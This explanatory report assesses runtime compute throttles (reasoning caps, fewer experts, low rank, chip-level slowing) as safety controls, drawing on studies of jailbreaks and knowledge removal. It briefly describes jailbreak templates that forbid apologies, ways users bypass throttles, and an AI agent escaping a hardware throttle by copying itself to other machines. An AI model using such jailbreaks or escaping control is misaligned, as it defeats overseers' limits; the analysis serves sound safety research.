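# Runtime capability throttles as safety controls for deployed AI models

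## What a runtime throttle is and what would make it a safety control

A runtime capability throttle is a setting that makes a trained AI model compute less while it answers. It doesn't change the stored model, and whoever controls the setting can turn it back up for the next request. Companies built most throttles to save money and time. Throttles could also matter for safety, because a model that computes less is probably worse at everything difficult, including helping someone design a weapon or break into a network. Even so, a throttle could still be a poor safety control because of how a model turns a question into an answer.

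### From question to answer

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and the models described in Kaplan (2026), *One Size Does Not Fit All*, pick each token from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000. To do this, the model runs through a stack of layers, which are repeated blocks of arithmetic. Kaplan's small models have between 24 and 32. Each layer takes a long list of numbers and adds something to it. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token with a high score, then the process repeats for the next token. The numbers that the layers multiply by are the model's weights, which are fixed in training and do not change when the model answers questions. Kaplan points out that the word "the" in a stock phrase takes as much arithmetic as the final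 digit of a calculation.

Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, a manual page for software that runs models, gives an example in which a user asks when a train that leaves at 4pm at 80 mph will catch one that left at 3pm at 60 mph. The model first writes that the early train is 60 miles ahead at 4pm and that the gap closes at 20 mph, so catching up takes three hours. It then gives the user the answer, 7pm, in a separate field. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, produced by the same layers and weights as the answer, and on hard problems it runs to thousands of tokens.

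So the cost of an answer is the number of tokens times the computation per token, and a throttle can cut either.

A reasoning-length cap limits how many tokens a model may use for thinking before it must answer. A thinking toggle turns off the written reasoning, usually by changing the template that wraps the user's request. Many commercial models have a looser control, an effort setting with levels such as low, medium and high. Anthropic's *Effort* page describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Lowering the setting reduces the model's tool use as well as its thinking.

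Other throttles reduce the computation for each token without limiting the number of tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted sum of their outputs. The throttle reduces how many experts process each token. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) cut one model from four active experts per token to three, out of 60, a change that takes one line of configuration in common serving software. An active-feature budget applies the same idea to smaller units by limiting how many internal features may be non-zero for each token.

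Lowering precision keeps every layer and expert but rounds the numbers. A number stored in 16 bits can take 65,536 values, compared with 16 values in 4 bits. Operators used to lower precision by making a separate, coarser copy of the model, which is not really a runtime setting. *Any-Rate* (2026) instead stores a single copy that can run at nine precisions between 2 and 8 bits, because a lower setting reads fewer slices of each number. *AutoEMatic* (2026) lets each request have its own precision, even when the machine processes several requests together.

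In early exit, a small trained component halfway through the model's layers predicts the next token. If its confidence passes a threshold, the software outputs that token and skips the remaining layers.

### A cap in operation

The reasoning-length cap is the easiest throttle to observe, because it sits in the decoder, the software that turns the model's scores into tokens. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection…* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) describes one exactly. A counter goes up by one for every token the model writes inside its thinking region. When the count reaches the budget, the decoder sets every token's score to minus infinity, except that of the marker that closes the thinking region. Every other token now has a probability of zero, so the closing marker comes next regardless of what the model was writing. The counter's starting state is easy to get wrong.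 It has to be "thinking", because the template opens the thinking region before the model writes anything.

vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, the manual page of a popular open-source serving program, has a request with a very tight cap. The question is which is greater, 9.11 or 9.8, and the budget is 10 tokens. An operator can have vLLM insert a sentence at the cut, such as "I have to give the solution based on the reasoning directly now", so that the break reads less abruptly. NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)* has a gentler version, which allows an overrun of 10% by default so that the model can finish its sentence. After that the limiter switches itself off, and the model writes its answer as usual.

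The decoder enforces this cap, whereas a model can overrun a length it was only asked to keep to. NVIDIA also offers a "low effort" option, which it describes as advisory, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends the decoder cap after a model exceeded the reasoning length requested in its prompt. But the cap limits only the length of the thinking, so the model can still write down afterwards anything it can recall without thinking.

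### Who holds the setting

The developer decides which settings exist. Anthropic keeps thinking on in Claude Opus 5.5, and a request to disable it returns an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists effort levels from low to max, with no "none" option. Both developers set a minimum and let customers use the highest setting, whereas a safety limit would need to cap the top of the range and leave the bottom open.

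Within that range, the business customer who builds a product on the model usually makes the choice. OpenAI and Anthropic both let such a customer send an effort level with each request. The customer may also let users choose. People who program with Claude Code select the level themselves, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a line of text in a user's message, such as "Please think hard before responding", can also raise the amount of thinking.

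Sometimes the choice is automatic. *NestedFP* (2025) describes a server that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic when traffic surges and back when it eases, so the precision used to compute an answer depends on how busy the server is. A limit could also be built into the chip, as some safety proposals suggest.

A runtime throttle differs from the controls that AI companies already rely on. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. Filters are separate programs that inspect requests or answers. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 that can decline a request, which another model may then take over (*Migration guide*). Access rules determine who may use a model, and the same guide refers customers to an account team for access. A throttle on its own does not depend on what the user wants or who the user is, so a chemistry student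 and a poisoner get the same weakened model. An operator could attach it to a monitor that lowers the setting on suspicious requests, which is roughly the "least-privilege" scheme in *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026), but much of the safety would then depend on the monitor.

### Three tests

A cost-saving setting only has to keep answers good enough for the price. A safety control also has to weaken dangerous abilities more than ordinary ones, have a predictable effect, and be hard for users and models to bypass, whether deliberately or not.

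Selectivity puts a number on the first requirement. Write D(g) for the model's success rate at setting g on dangerous tasks, leaving refusals aside, O(g) for its success rate on ordinary tasks, and "max" for the setting with no throttle. Then

Selectivity = [1 − D(g)/D(max)] ÷ [1 − O(g)/O(max)]

Selectivity is the share of dangerous ability that the throttle removes, divided by the share of ordinary ability it removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that success on dangerous tasks falls from 40% to 20% and success on ordinary tasks falls from 90% to 81%. The model has lost half of its dangerous ability and a tenth of its ordinary ability, so selectivity is 5. If ordinary success had fallen to 45%, selectivity would be 1, and the operator would have done about as well to deploy a weaker model. A throttle must have selectivity above 1 to be a safety control. Both losses should be reported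 with the ratio, because when ordinary performance hardly changes, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can be enormous by chance.

We might expect more than 1 if dangerous work is longer and harder than most of what people ask for, because a shortage of computation would then impair it first. That seems plausible for a long cyberattack but much less so for a dangerous fact that fits in a sentence. Some ordinary work is also just as hard as dangerous work. For example, finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it.

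A safety test should also measure how many harmless tasks a model completes, because a model can score well on harmful tasks by not acting. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, on harmful tasks and on harmless versions of the same tasks. All five configurations of proprietary models took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of cases. Three of them achieved this partly by not acting, and completed only between 24.2% and 65.5% of the harmless tasks, while the other general-purpose models completed more than 90%. Only one of the five, GPT-6.1-sol at low effort, was both safe and useful, taking the harmful action in 3.6% of cases and completing 83.6% of the harmless tasks.

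A numeric setting alone doesn't meet the predictability requirement, because the same number can have quite different effects. Oladri and colleagues capped a 7-billion-parameter model's thinking at 256 tokens, and it kept at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy on grade-school maths problems. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) applied a 256-token limit to the thinking and the answer together, using a model of similar size and the same set of problems. Accuracy was 18.0%, against 87.5% with thinking switched off, and 98.6% of the reasoning attempts hit the limit before they were done.

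The measurements that engineers use to tune a throttle can mislead too. Researchers usually evaluate early exit by checking how often the early token matches what the full model would have written. Kaplan tested the configuration that did best on that kind of check on arithmetic questions. Three models that had each answered 60 correctly with all their layers running answered between 10 and 28 correctly in that configuration. A single wrong digit makes an answer wrong, however many of the words around it are right. A safety control could just as easily have the opposite problem, where a setting that seems to severely impair the model on a benchmark leaves the dangerous ability in place.

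Many current settings are not designed to resist circumvention. In vLLM, an operator can turn thinking off for a whole server, but any customer can turn it back on for a single request because the request always overrides the server's default. That is sensible for a convenience feature, but it disqualifies the setting as a safety limit. A user can also get around a throttle without special access by splitting a task into pieces or trying many times, and a model can do so by continuing to reason inside its answer.

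### Willingness and ability

A throttle may also change how likely a model is to comply with harmful requests, which the selectivity ratio leaves out. This omission is a problem because the model does harm only if it complies.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer anyway. One template that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used forbids the model to apologise or add disclaimers, and another dictates the first words of its reply. The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Over-refusal is the opposite mistake, in which a model refuses a harmless question because it looks harmful, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures both, as most careful work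 now does, because a model that refused everything would have a harmful compliance rate of zero. The selectivity ratio counts over-refusal as lost performance on ordinary tasks.

Expected harm at setting g is then the product of two quantities:

Expected harm = C(g) × Q(g)

C(g) is the harmful compliance rate, and Q(g) is the average usefulness, from 0 to 1, of the model's help when it complies. If a refusal counts as zero help, their product is the average help the model gives per harmful request. It does not account for how many such requests arrive or how much harm each would cause if it succeeded.

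Jailbreak researchers drew this distinction first. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) noted that many papers counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their scoring rule gives a refusal zero and any other reply the average of two marks, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. Compared with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, while their rule overstated it by 0.01.

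Q is the harder half to measure, because few people can judge whether bomb instructions would work and nobody should test them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then broke the refusal with eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. Some jailbreaks barely reduced the model's accuracy, but others cut it by as much as 92%, even where they got past the refusal nearly every time. This shows that a model's willingness to answer can change separately from its ability to answer correctly.

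With a throttle the worry is that they move in opposite directions. The figures in this table are invented:

| Setting | C(g) | Q(g) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No throttle | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Throttle, refusal unchanged | 10% | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Throttle, refusal weakened | 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The throttle halves the usefulness of each harmful answer, so harm also halves if the model keeps refusing at the same rate. If the model also begins to answer three times as many harmful requests, harm is 50% higher than with no throttle. The break-even point here is a compliance rate of 20%, double the original 10%. For a model that refuses nearly everything, even a small rise in compliance can cancel the whole benefit. If the rate starts at 1%, a rise to 2% is enough, and a difference that small is hard to detect without thousands of test requests.

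Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured a change of this kind. When they cut the number of active experts per token in Qwen1.5-MoE from four to three, its compliance rate under the jailbreak that forbids apologies rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. Q would have to fall by 28% to offset that increase. They did not measure Q, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by less than two points, so a 28% drop in Q seems unlikely. Compliance rose significantly on three of the nine models they tested and fell on two others.

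## Proposals to limit computation for safety's sake

Some researchers have proposed limiting computation to make AI systems safer. Their designs either weaken a model, which makes its answers worse, or slow it down, which delays its answers without making them worse. The two approaches protect against different dangers, so a convincing argument for one may not support the other.

### From human-sized computers to hourly limits

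In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) suggested holding a future human-level AI to human limits by capping its operations per second at what a brain performs and restricting its memory. They considered it unsafe to give the system enough storage for an offline copy of Wikipedia, which takes up far less space than the weights of a large language model do now.

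Trazzi and Yampolskiy also pointed out two weaknesses in their proposal. A machine that works at human speed could still reason much better than any human, because a hardware limit controls only how fast it thinks. The machine could also buy extra computing power online, so they had to assume another safeguard would prevent this.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) discusses what a company should do when a model it has already released turns out to be dangerous. The options range from blocking individual users to destroying the model, and some of those in between limit computation. A company could shrink the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once), reset each session after a certain number of prompts, or cap the number of prompts per hour.

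The proposal illustrates the hourly cap with an invented case. A company raises its limit, and agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour can now run without stopping. Journalists then discover that someone is using these agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and keeps it for several months while it tracks down the people responsible. An hourly cap makes sense here because the campaign needs a great many prompts, but it would not stop a user who needs only one.

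O'Brien and colleagues wrote a planning document and did not test any of these measures. They limit their advice to models that the developer serves through its own interface, since nobody can enforce such restrictions on a model whose weights are public. A follow-up report, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), repeats the list and adds that a company needs continuous monitoring and thresholds for acting.

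### Why a limit might be firmer than a refusal

A model that has learned to refuse a request still has the weights that could produce the harmful answer. Rauba and colleagues express the danger as a formula. If a prompt draws out the harmful answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Removing the computation that produces the answer should reduce the chance of success to zero, however many times someone tries. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) similarly expect restrictions on a model's abilities to give "stronger assurances against jailbreaks and misuse" than steering its behaviour or classifying its requests.

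This argument is good if the throttle reduces p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, to zero. If it only cuts p from 1% to 0.1%, the same formula still applies, and an attacker needs about a thousand attempts instead of a hundred. How much the extra attempts matter depends on the task. A hacker can see immediately whether an exploit works and can discard hundreds of failures, whereas someone following instructions for a toxin may not find out which version was right until it is too late.

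The limit also holds only while the operator controls the setting. The stored weights are complete, so anyone who steals them or gains control of the server can run the full model. A throttle can also weaken the model's refusals, as happened when Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues removed one active expert. In that case, p could even rise.

Rauba and colleagues say that their method restricts a model more firmly than early exit or lower precision does. They argue that those techniques make a model more efficient without limiting what it can do, because a user can still get the same behaviour by retrying or writing a longer prompt. That is true of an early-exit system that runs its later layers when needed, but a fixed early exit that no user could remove would restrict the model in the same sense as Rauba and colleagues' method.

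### Least-privilege language models

In computer security, the principle of least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions it needs. Rauba and colleagues (ICML 2026) apply this principle inside a language model, where privilege is the amount of internal computation a request may use.

Their system has three parts. A monitor gathers signals about the request, which could include its text and who sent it. An allocator turns those signals into a setting, g. An enforcer then applies g inside the model while it answers. The allocator has to solve this problem:

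minimise the average of g(x), subject to average task score ≥ u₀

Here x is a request and u₀ is the performance that the operator requires. The problem contains no term for harm. An allocator that solves it gives each request as little computation as it can while still meeting u₀, so harder requests get more.

The enforcer relies on a piece of linear algebra. Much of a layer's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a grid of weights, W. Rauba and colleagues replace the grid with a sum of simpler grids, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The setting determines how many of them the model uses:

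W(g) = (column 1 × row 1) + … + (column g × row g)

Mathematicians call each of these a rank-one term, and g is the maximum rank of the sum. Take a tiny layer with two terms. The first has the column (2, 2) and the row (1, 1). The second has the column (1, −1) and the row (1, −1). To apply a term, the layer multiplies the input by the row, adds up the results to get a single number, and multiplies the column by that number. The layer then gives these outputs:

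| Input | Output with both terms (g = 2) | Output with one term (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

With one term, the layer gives the same output for the first two inputs, so any task that depends on the difference between them fails. The output for the third input doesn't change. Lowering the rank can therefore ruin one ability and leave another intact, as a safety control needs to do, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the dangerous ability is the one lost.

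Real layers have many more terms. The full rank is 896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2,048 in Pythia-1B, two of the small open models in the experiments. A low setting reduces computation, but a high one can increase it. In a square layer of width 2,048, multiplying by the rows and then the columns takes twice as much arithmetic at full rank as multiplying by the original grid, and it takes less only below rank 1,024.

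A developer has to prepare a model with further training before an operator can split up its weights and drop terms. When Rauba and colleagues dropped terms from a finished model without this preparation, its predictions of ordinary text deteriorated severely and unevenly, well before they reached the low ranks. They then trained the model further, running it at each step at full rank and at a randomly chosen lower rank. They adjusted the columns and rows to reduce both errors, with a learned weighting to balance the two. After about a billion tokens of general text, the predictions stayed close to full quality at all but the lowest ranks. Once the model is prepared, a single stored copy can run at every setting.

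### What happened at low rank

The first experiments used puzzles that Rauba and colleagues could make harder in steps. The model had to judge, for instance, whether a string of brackets was balanced, and the harder strings were longer and more deeply nested. As they lowered the rank, the hard puzzles failed first and the easy ones mostly survived. That is encouraging if dangerous work is harder than ordinary work. The table gives accuracy at full rank and at a sixteenth of it:

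| Puzzle | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the brackets balanced? | 99% → 92% | 99% → 87% | 100% → 98% |
| Which string is longer? | 99% → 71% | 99% → 96% | 100% → 96% |
| Does one string contain another? | 100% → 78% | 100% → 76% | 100% → 97% |

These figures give less reason to think the effects are predictable. The same cut lowers Qwen's score on comparing lengths by 28 points and Pythia's by only three. Llama's scores barely change on any puzzle. An operator who measured the setting's effect on one model would learn little about its effect on the next, and would need to test every model on every ability that mattered.

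Rauba and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the rank. The most efficient method started each puzzle at the lowest rank and raised it whenever the model's confidence in its answer was low. With this method, Qwen reached 90% accuracy on the substring puzzle at an average rank of 178, compared with 93% at a fixed rank of 299. However, the model has to run again each time the rank goes up.

Giving a model more computation when it is unsure is close to backwards for safety. A hard question about making a virus more contagious would leave the model unsure, so the allocator would give it more computation. A safe version needs a monitor that can recognise danger and overrule the request for more computation. Rauba and colleagues allow for such a monitor in their design, but in their experiments the allocators received only the prompt as a signal and responded to difficulty. A company with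 a reliable danger monitor could also refuse dangerous requests. A throttle would have an advantage in doubtful cases, where a somewhat weaker answer does less damage to an honest user than a refusal.

### Removing chemistry

In a second set of experiments, Rauba and colleagues reduced the rank of one weight matrix at a time in Qwen2.5-0.5B and measured the effect on MMLU exam questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most reductions made no detectable difference. A few lowered the score in particular subjects, and the matrices at the output end of each block tended to matter most. The effects became more widespread as the rank fell.

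They then searched for combinations of reductions that would remove a chosen subject. The search rated each combination by the average score on the subjects to keep minus twice the average score on the subjects to suppress, with a heavy penalty if any subject to keep lost more than one percentage point. It found combinations that lowered scores in chemistry alone, or in chemistry and biology together, without much loss in the other subjects.

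This is the paper's most promising result by the selectivity test, because the setting affects one subject far more than the rest. But that subject is chemistry, and most people who ask about it are harmless. Exam scores are also a poor measure of danger, since a model can do worse on multiple-choice questions and still be able to describe a synthesis, or score just as well and be useless in a laboratory. And a model with half a billion parameters is tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show that the setting would remove a frontier model's knowledge of chemistry as selectively.

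### Gone, or just unspoken?

A model that fails a question at low rank might still work out the answer internally without expressing it. Rauba and colleagues tested this with Pythia-1B and the bracket puzzle. They told the model to be unhelpful and write a poem about the moon instead of answering. They then trained a probe, a simple program meant to read the correct answer from the numbers in the model's last layer.

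At rank 512 and above, the model wrote no useful answers, but the probe recovered the answers almost as accurately as the model gave them when asked normally. The instruction had changed what the model wrote but left the computation intact. At rank 64 and below, both the probe and the model's own attempts to answer did no better than guessing. Rauba and colleagues conclude that a low rank removes the ability itself.

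That seems right for brackets, or nearly so. The probe can only find information that a weighted sum of the numbers it reads will reveal, so its failure doesn't quite prove that nothing is there. The bigger problem is that the test used a different ability and a different kind of cut from the ones that matter for safety. Balancing brackets is a calculation, whereas much of chemistry is recall. The test also lowered the rank throughout the model, while the chemistry experiment made a few local reductions and left most of the network unchanged. Chemistry knowledge could survive such reductions in a form that a rephrased question would bring out.

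Rauba and colleagues are inconsistent about whether suppressed capabilities can be recovered. One appendix says that repeated querying or prompt search "cannot recover suppressed capabilities without escalation", but their impact statement says that these capabilities "may be recoverable under adaptive prompting or downstream fine-tuning". Elsewhere they say that a privilege setting is not a safety solution by itself. The more cautious statement is more credible because their experiments didn't test whether prompting or fine-tuning could recover a suppressed subject. The first statement would be true of an ability that had fallen to zero, but they showed a fall to chance only for brackets.

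### Training a model so that the danger comes away

Roland and colleagues arrange a model's knowledge during training so that an operator can switch parts of it off later, instead of having to find that knowledge wherever ordinary training left it. They add a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, training always updates the virology modules but updates the shared weights only half the time. To withhold virology from a user, the operator runs the model without the virology modules.

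The score measures how well the model predicts text on the subject. A score of 1 means that it does as well as an ordinary model at the end of its training, and 0.6 means that it does as well as one 60% of the way through. In a test on children's stories, a model without its module for stories about deadlines scored 0.61 on those stories. A separate model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65. Scores on topics whose modules were switched on averaged 0.95.

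The modules can also be turned on partway, which an operator could use to give a user partial access. In an 800-million-parameter model trained on web text and scientific papers, Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised the number, the virology score rose steadily to about 0.98, while the score on general text stayed at about 1. They got the same pattern for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

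However, a score of 0.6 does not amount to ignorance. Roland and colleagues suspect that in small models most of the remaining score reflects general knowledge of language, and the gap did widen as they scaled up to 5 billion parameters. But they measured only text prediction, so they can't say how much less a user could do. They also don't know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

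In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar separation in already trained mixture-of-experts models. They added eight new experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the model used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text could change only the new experts, and the old experts had to handle ordinary text without them. A cleanup step then disrupted most of the hazardous knowledge left in the old experts.

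Their best result came from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With the new experts, it correctly answered 80.8% of the questions in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Without them, it correctly answered 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and its MMLU score fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. Removing the experts therefore lowered its WMDP-Bio score by 60% and its MMLU score by 3.6%. The ratio of these losses, called selectivity, is about 17.

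The selectivity figure depends heavily on the choice of ordinary test. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4, its score on a test of that knowledge fell from 38.9% to 29.4%. The selectivity is about 30 when measured against MMLU, but 1.6 against a school mathematics test, on which the model's score fell from 63.1% to 53.6%. Removing hazardous biology knowledge also made the models less useful to honest users in biology. The ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of the marks the models lost.

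Jin and colleagues physically removed the experts for most of their measurements, but hiding them from the router gave the same scores within the margin of error. A single copy of the model could therefore serve cleared researchers with the experts available and everyone else without them. Hiding experts is a runtime setting but not strictly a throttle, because each token still passes through eight experts and the model computes as much as before.

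In a control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, removing eight original experts per layer at random and keeping the new ones barely changed the hazardous-biology score, which went from 79.4% to 78.9%. Removing the eight new experts instead lowered it to 64.3%, even before the cleanup step. MMLU was about 82% in both cases. Because both cuts were the same size, the difference came from which experts were removed, and a setting that controls only the amount of computation cannot select them.

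Jin and colleagues also report that their removal holds up under further training. With their method, Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 42.8% on the biology test after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. After the same training, a version treated with RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge from weights, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The comparison is not fully direct, because they fine-tuned their own model with the new experts attached, so that those experts absorbed whatever hazardous knowledge came back, and then removed them. An outsider who has only the public version can't do this, so the result doesn't show how that version would hold up if an outsider fine-tuned it.

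### Slowing the chip

All of these settings are in software, and a capable AI agent with control of a server might be able to change them. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* proposes moving the limit into the chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), with two colleagues at Princeton University, assume an adversary that can run any code on the machine and rewrite its own programs. The adversary may be an AI agent, a person or both, and the person may have physical access to the chip, but they assume that neither can alter its circuits. Software cannot see or change the proposed throttle, which acts on a signal from a detector on the chip or on a cryptographically signed message from a trusted authority. They leave the detection of dangerous models to others.

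The chips that run large models can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch numbers from main memory. To avoid waiting, they keep numbers that they will soon need in smaller, faster memories. Ma and Forzani throttle these memories in four ways. The chip can use less of its main cache, wait longer for each reply from the cache, or receive replies less often. It can also make fewer simultaneous reads from the small memory inside each processor core. They simulated the effects on an NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre chip. The table shows how much speed the model lost at the deepest setting of each, which was an eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay:

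| What the throttle changes | Loss of speed when reading the prompt | Loss of speed when writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay before the cache replies | 3% | 80% |
| Rate of replies from the cache | 66% | 19% |
| Simultaneous reads inside each core | 63% | 17% |

A loss of 80% means that the work takes five times as long. The two columns differ so much because a model processes prompts and generates text in different ways. It processes thousands of prompt tokens together and reuses the same weights, so it needs a large cache, and there is always other work to do while it waits for data to arrive. It generates text one token at a time for each user, which leaves little other work to do during the wait, so every delay slows the output. To slow both, the authority would have to combine settings.

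The throttles act almost at once. The cut in cache size was the slowest, taking about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect. The paper gives this as roughly 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second it is about 57 microseconds. Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, from physics simulation to graphics. Five slowed down much less than the language model did, and the exception relied on the same memory inside the cores.

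Ma and Forzani think a model could not overcome a throttle through optimisation, because the programs they tested already adapt to the resources available and would have little left to gain. If the AI switched to a smaller model to regain its speed, the throttle would still have succeeded, since the smaller model would be less capable. This argument applies only to the throttled chip. An agent that could copy itself to other machines, or rent them, would escape the throttle, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy worried.

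Nobody has built the throttle yet. The circuits would be small, with around 10,000 or fewer extra one-bit storage cells for each setting on a chip with billions of transistors. But manufacturers would have to build them into new chips, and data centres would have to replace their old ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty ways of governing AI through hardware and found that most enforcement mechanisms built into chips still need research. One such mechanism, proposed by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. Ansari cites an estimate that developing on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. Many governments would also reject chips that a foreign power could slow down remotely.

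### What a delay is worth

A slower chip gives the same answers because it does the same arithmetic, and the cache only affects how long the numbers take to arrive. Lowering the rank changes the arithmetic, so it can change the answers. In the example above, the full layer gave (3, 1) and the one-term layer gave (2, 2).

Ma and Forzani define capability as a combination of the quality of a model's output and the speed at which the model produces it, so by their definition a slower model is less capable. Whether it is also less dangerous depends on what someone uses it for. Suppose a throttle cuts a model's speed from 50 tokens per second to 10. A 500-token set of instructions for making a poison then takes 50 seconds instead of 10, a delay that would hardly hinder a poisoner. An agent that writes a million tokens while breaking into a company needs about 28 hours instead of five and a half,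 so security staff who notice something odd overnight would still have the next day to stop it.

A delay is valuable when someone is watching and can use the time. It also reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make in an hour, as the hourly prompt limit does in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. An attacker can make up much of that loss by running five throttled chips in parallel if the work divides into independent pieces. A single long chain of reasoning is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before.

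Throttling a chip hinders everyone who uses it. Ma and Forzani's settings distinguish language models from other software, but they can't distinguish a dangerous conversation from a harmless one on the same machine. With no time limit, the throttle reduces capability in neither conversation, so the selectivity ratio is undefined (zero divided by zero).

A deadline changes this, because a slow model that runs out of time is in effect a weaker one. If the agent in the example had only an hour before the company changed its passwords, it would get through 36,000 tokens at the throttled speed instead of 180,000. Its chance of success would depend on how much it could do with a fifth of the tokens.

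## Token budgets and success on dangerous and ordinary tasks

A token budget is the most tokens a model may read and write on one attempt at a task. Cutting an agent's budget to a fifth may remove most of its chance of success or hardly any of it, depending on how steeply success rises with the budget. A capability curve plots success on a set of tasks against the computation allowed. With one curve for dangerous tasks and another for ordinary ones, an operator can calculate the selectivity of any cap.

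### How evaluators draw the curves

The widest set of curves comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. They added earlier AISI results on two sets of hacking tasks, bringing the total to 12 models. Budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt for the main tasks, and up to 100 million for hacking.

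No model can hold that much text in its context window at once. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary the model had written. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts at the main tasks, the software told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only acknowledged the answer. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

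One long attempt can be scored at every budget up to its own limit. If a model first solves a task after 6 million tokens, the attempt counts as a failure at any budget below 6 million and as a success at any budget above. Averaging the scores at each budget gives the success curve. This saves a great deal of money over running separate attempts at each budget, but the model never works under the smaller caps. A model that knew it had only a million tokens might plan its work differently and do better than the curve suggests.

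The evaluators also wanted to measure ability, so nobody in these experiments tried to get around a limit. An attacker could do so by, for instance, copying the model's summary into a new session and continuing. The curves show how a cap affects someone who accepts it, which is a best case for the operator.

In the main experiments, McFadyen and colleagues limited each call to the model to 16,000 reasoning tokens, whatever the total budget. A long task consists of many calls, so the models could still use millions of tokens. An operator who wants to stop long tasks therefore has to cap the total number of tokens, not just the reasoning in each call.

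### Where more tokens help

The table shows the average gain when McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from the top of the range that published tests usually allow:

| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at a computer's command line (TerminalBench) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| Changes to real software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
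| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Expert academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Hard medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two gains of about 12 points varied widely between models, and the mathematics set had only twelve problems.

Lower caps reduce performance on software work more than the first two rows suggest, because the usual budgets in those rows are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software sets and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

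The medical scores are the exception, because they levelled off within 16,000 tokens for all six models. A cap at that level would have barely lowered them. McFadyen and colleagues are unsure why the scores levelled off so early. The questions may depend on knowledge that a model either has or lacks, but the small model that graded the answers may also have been unable to recognise better ones.

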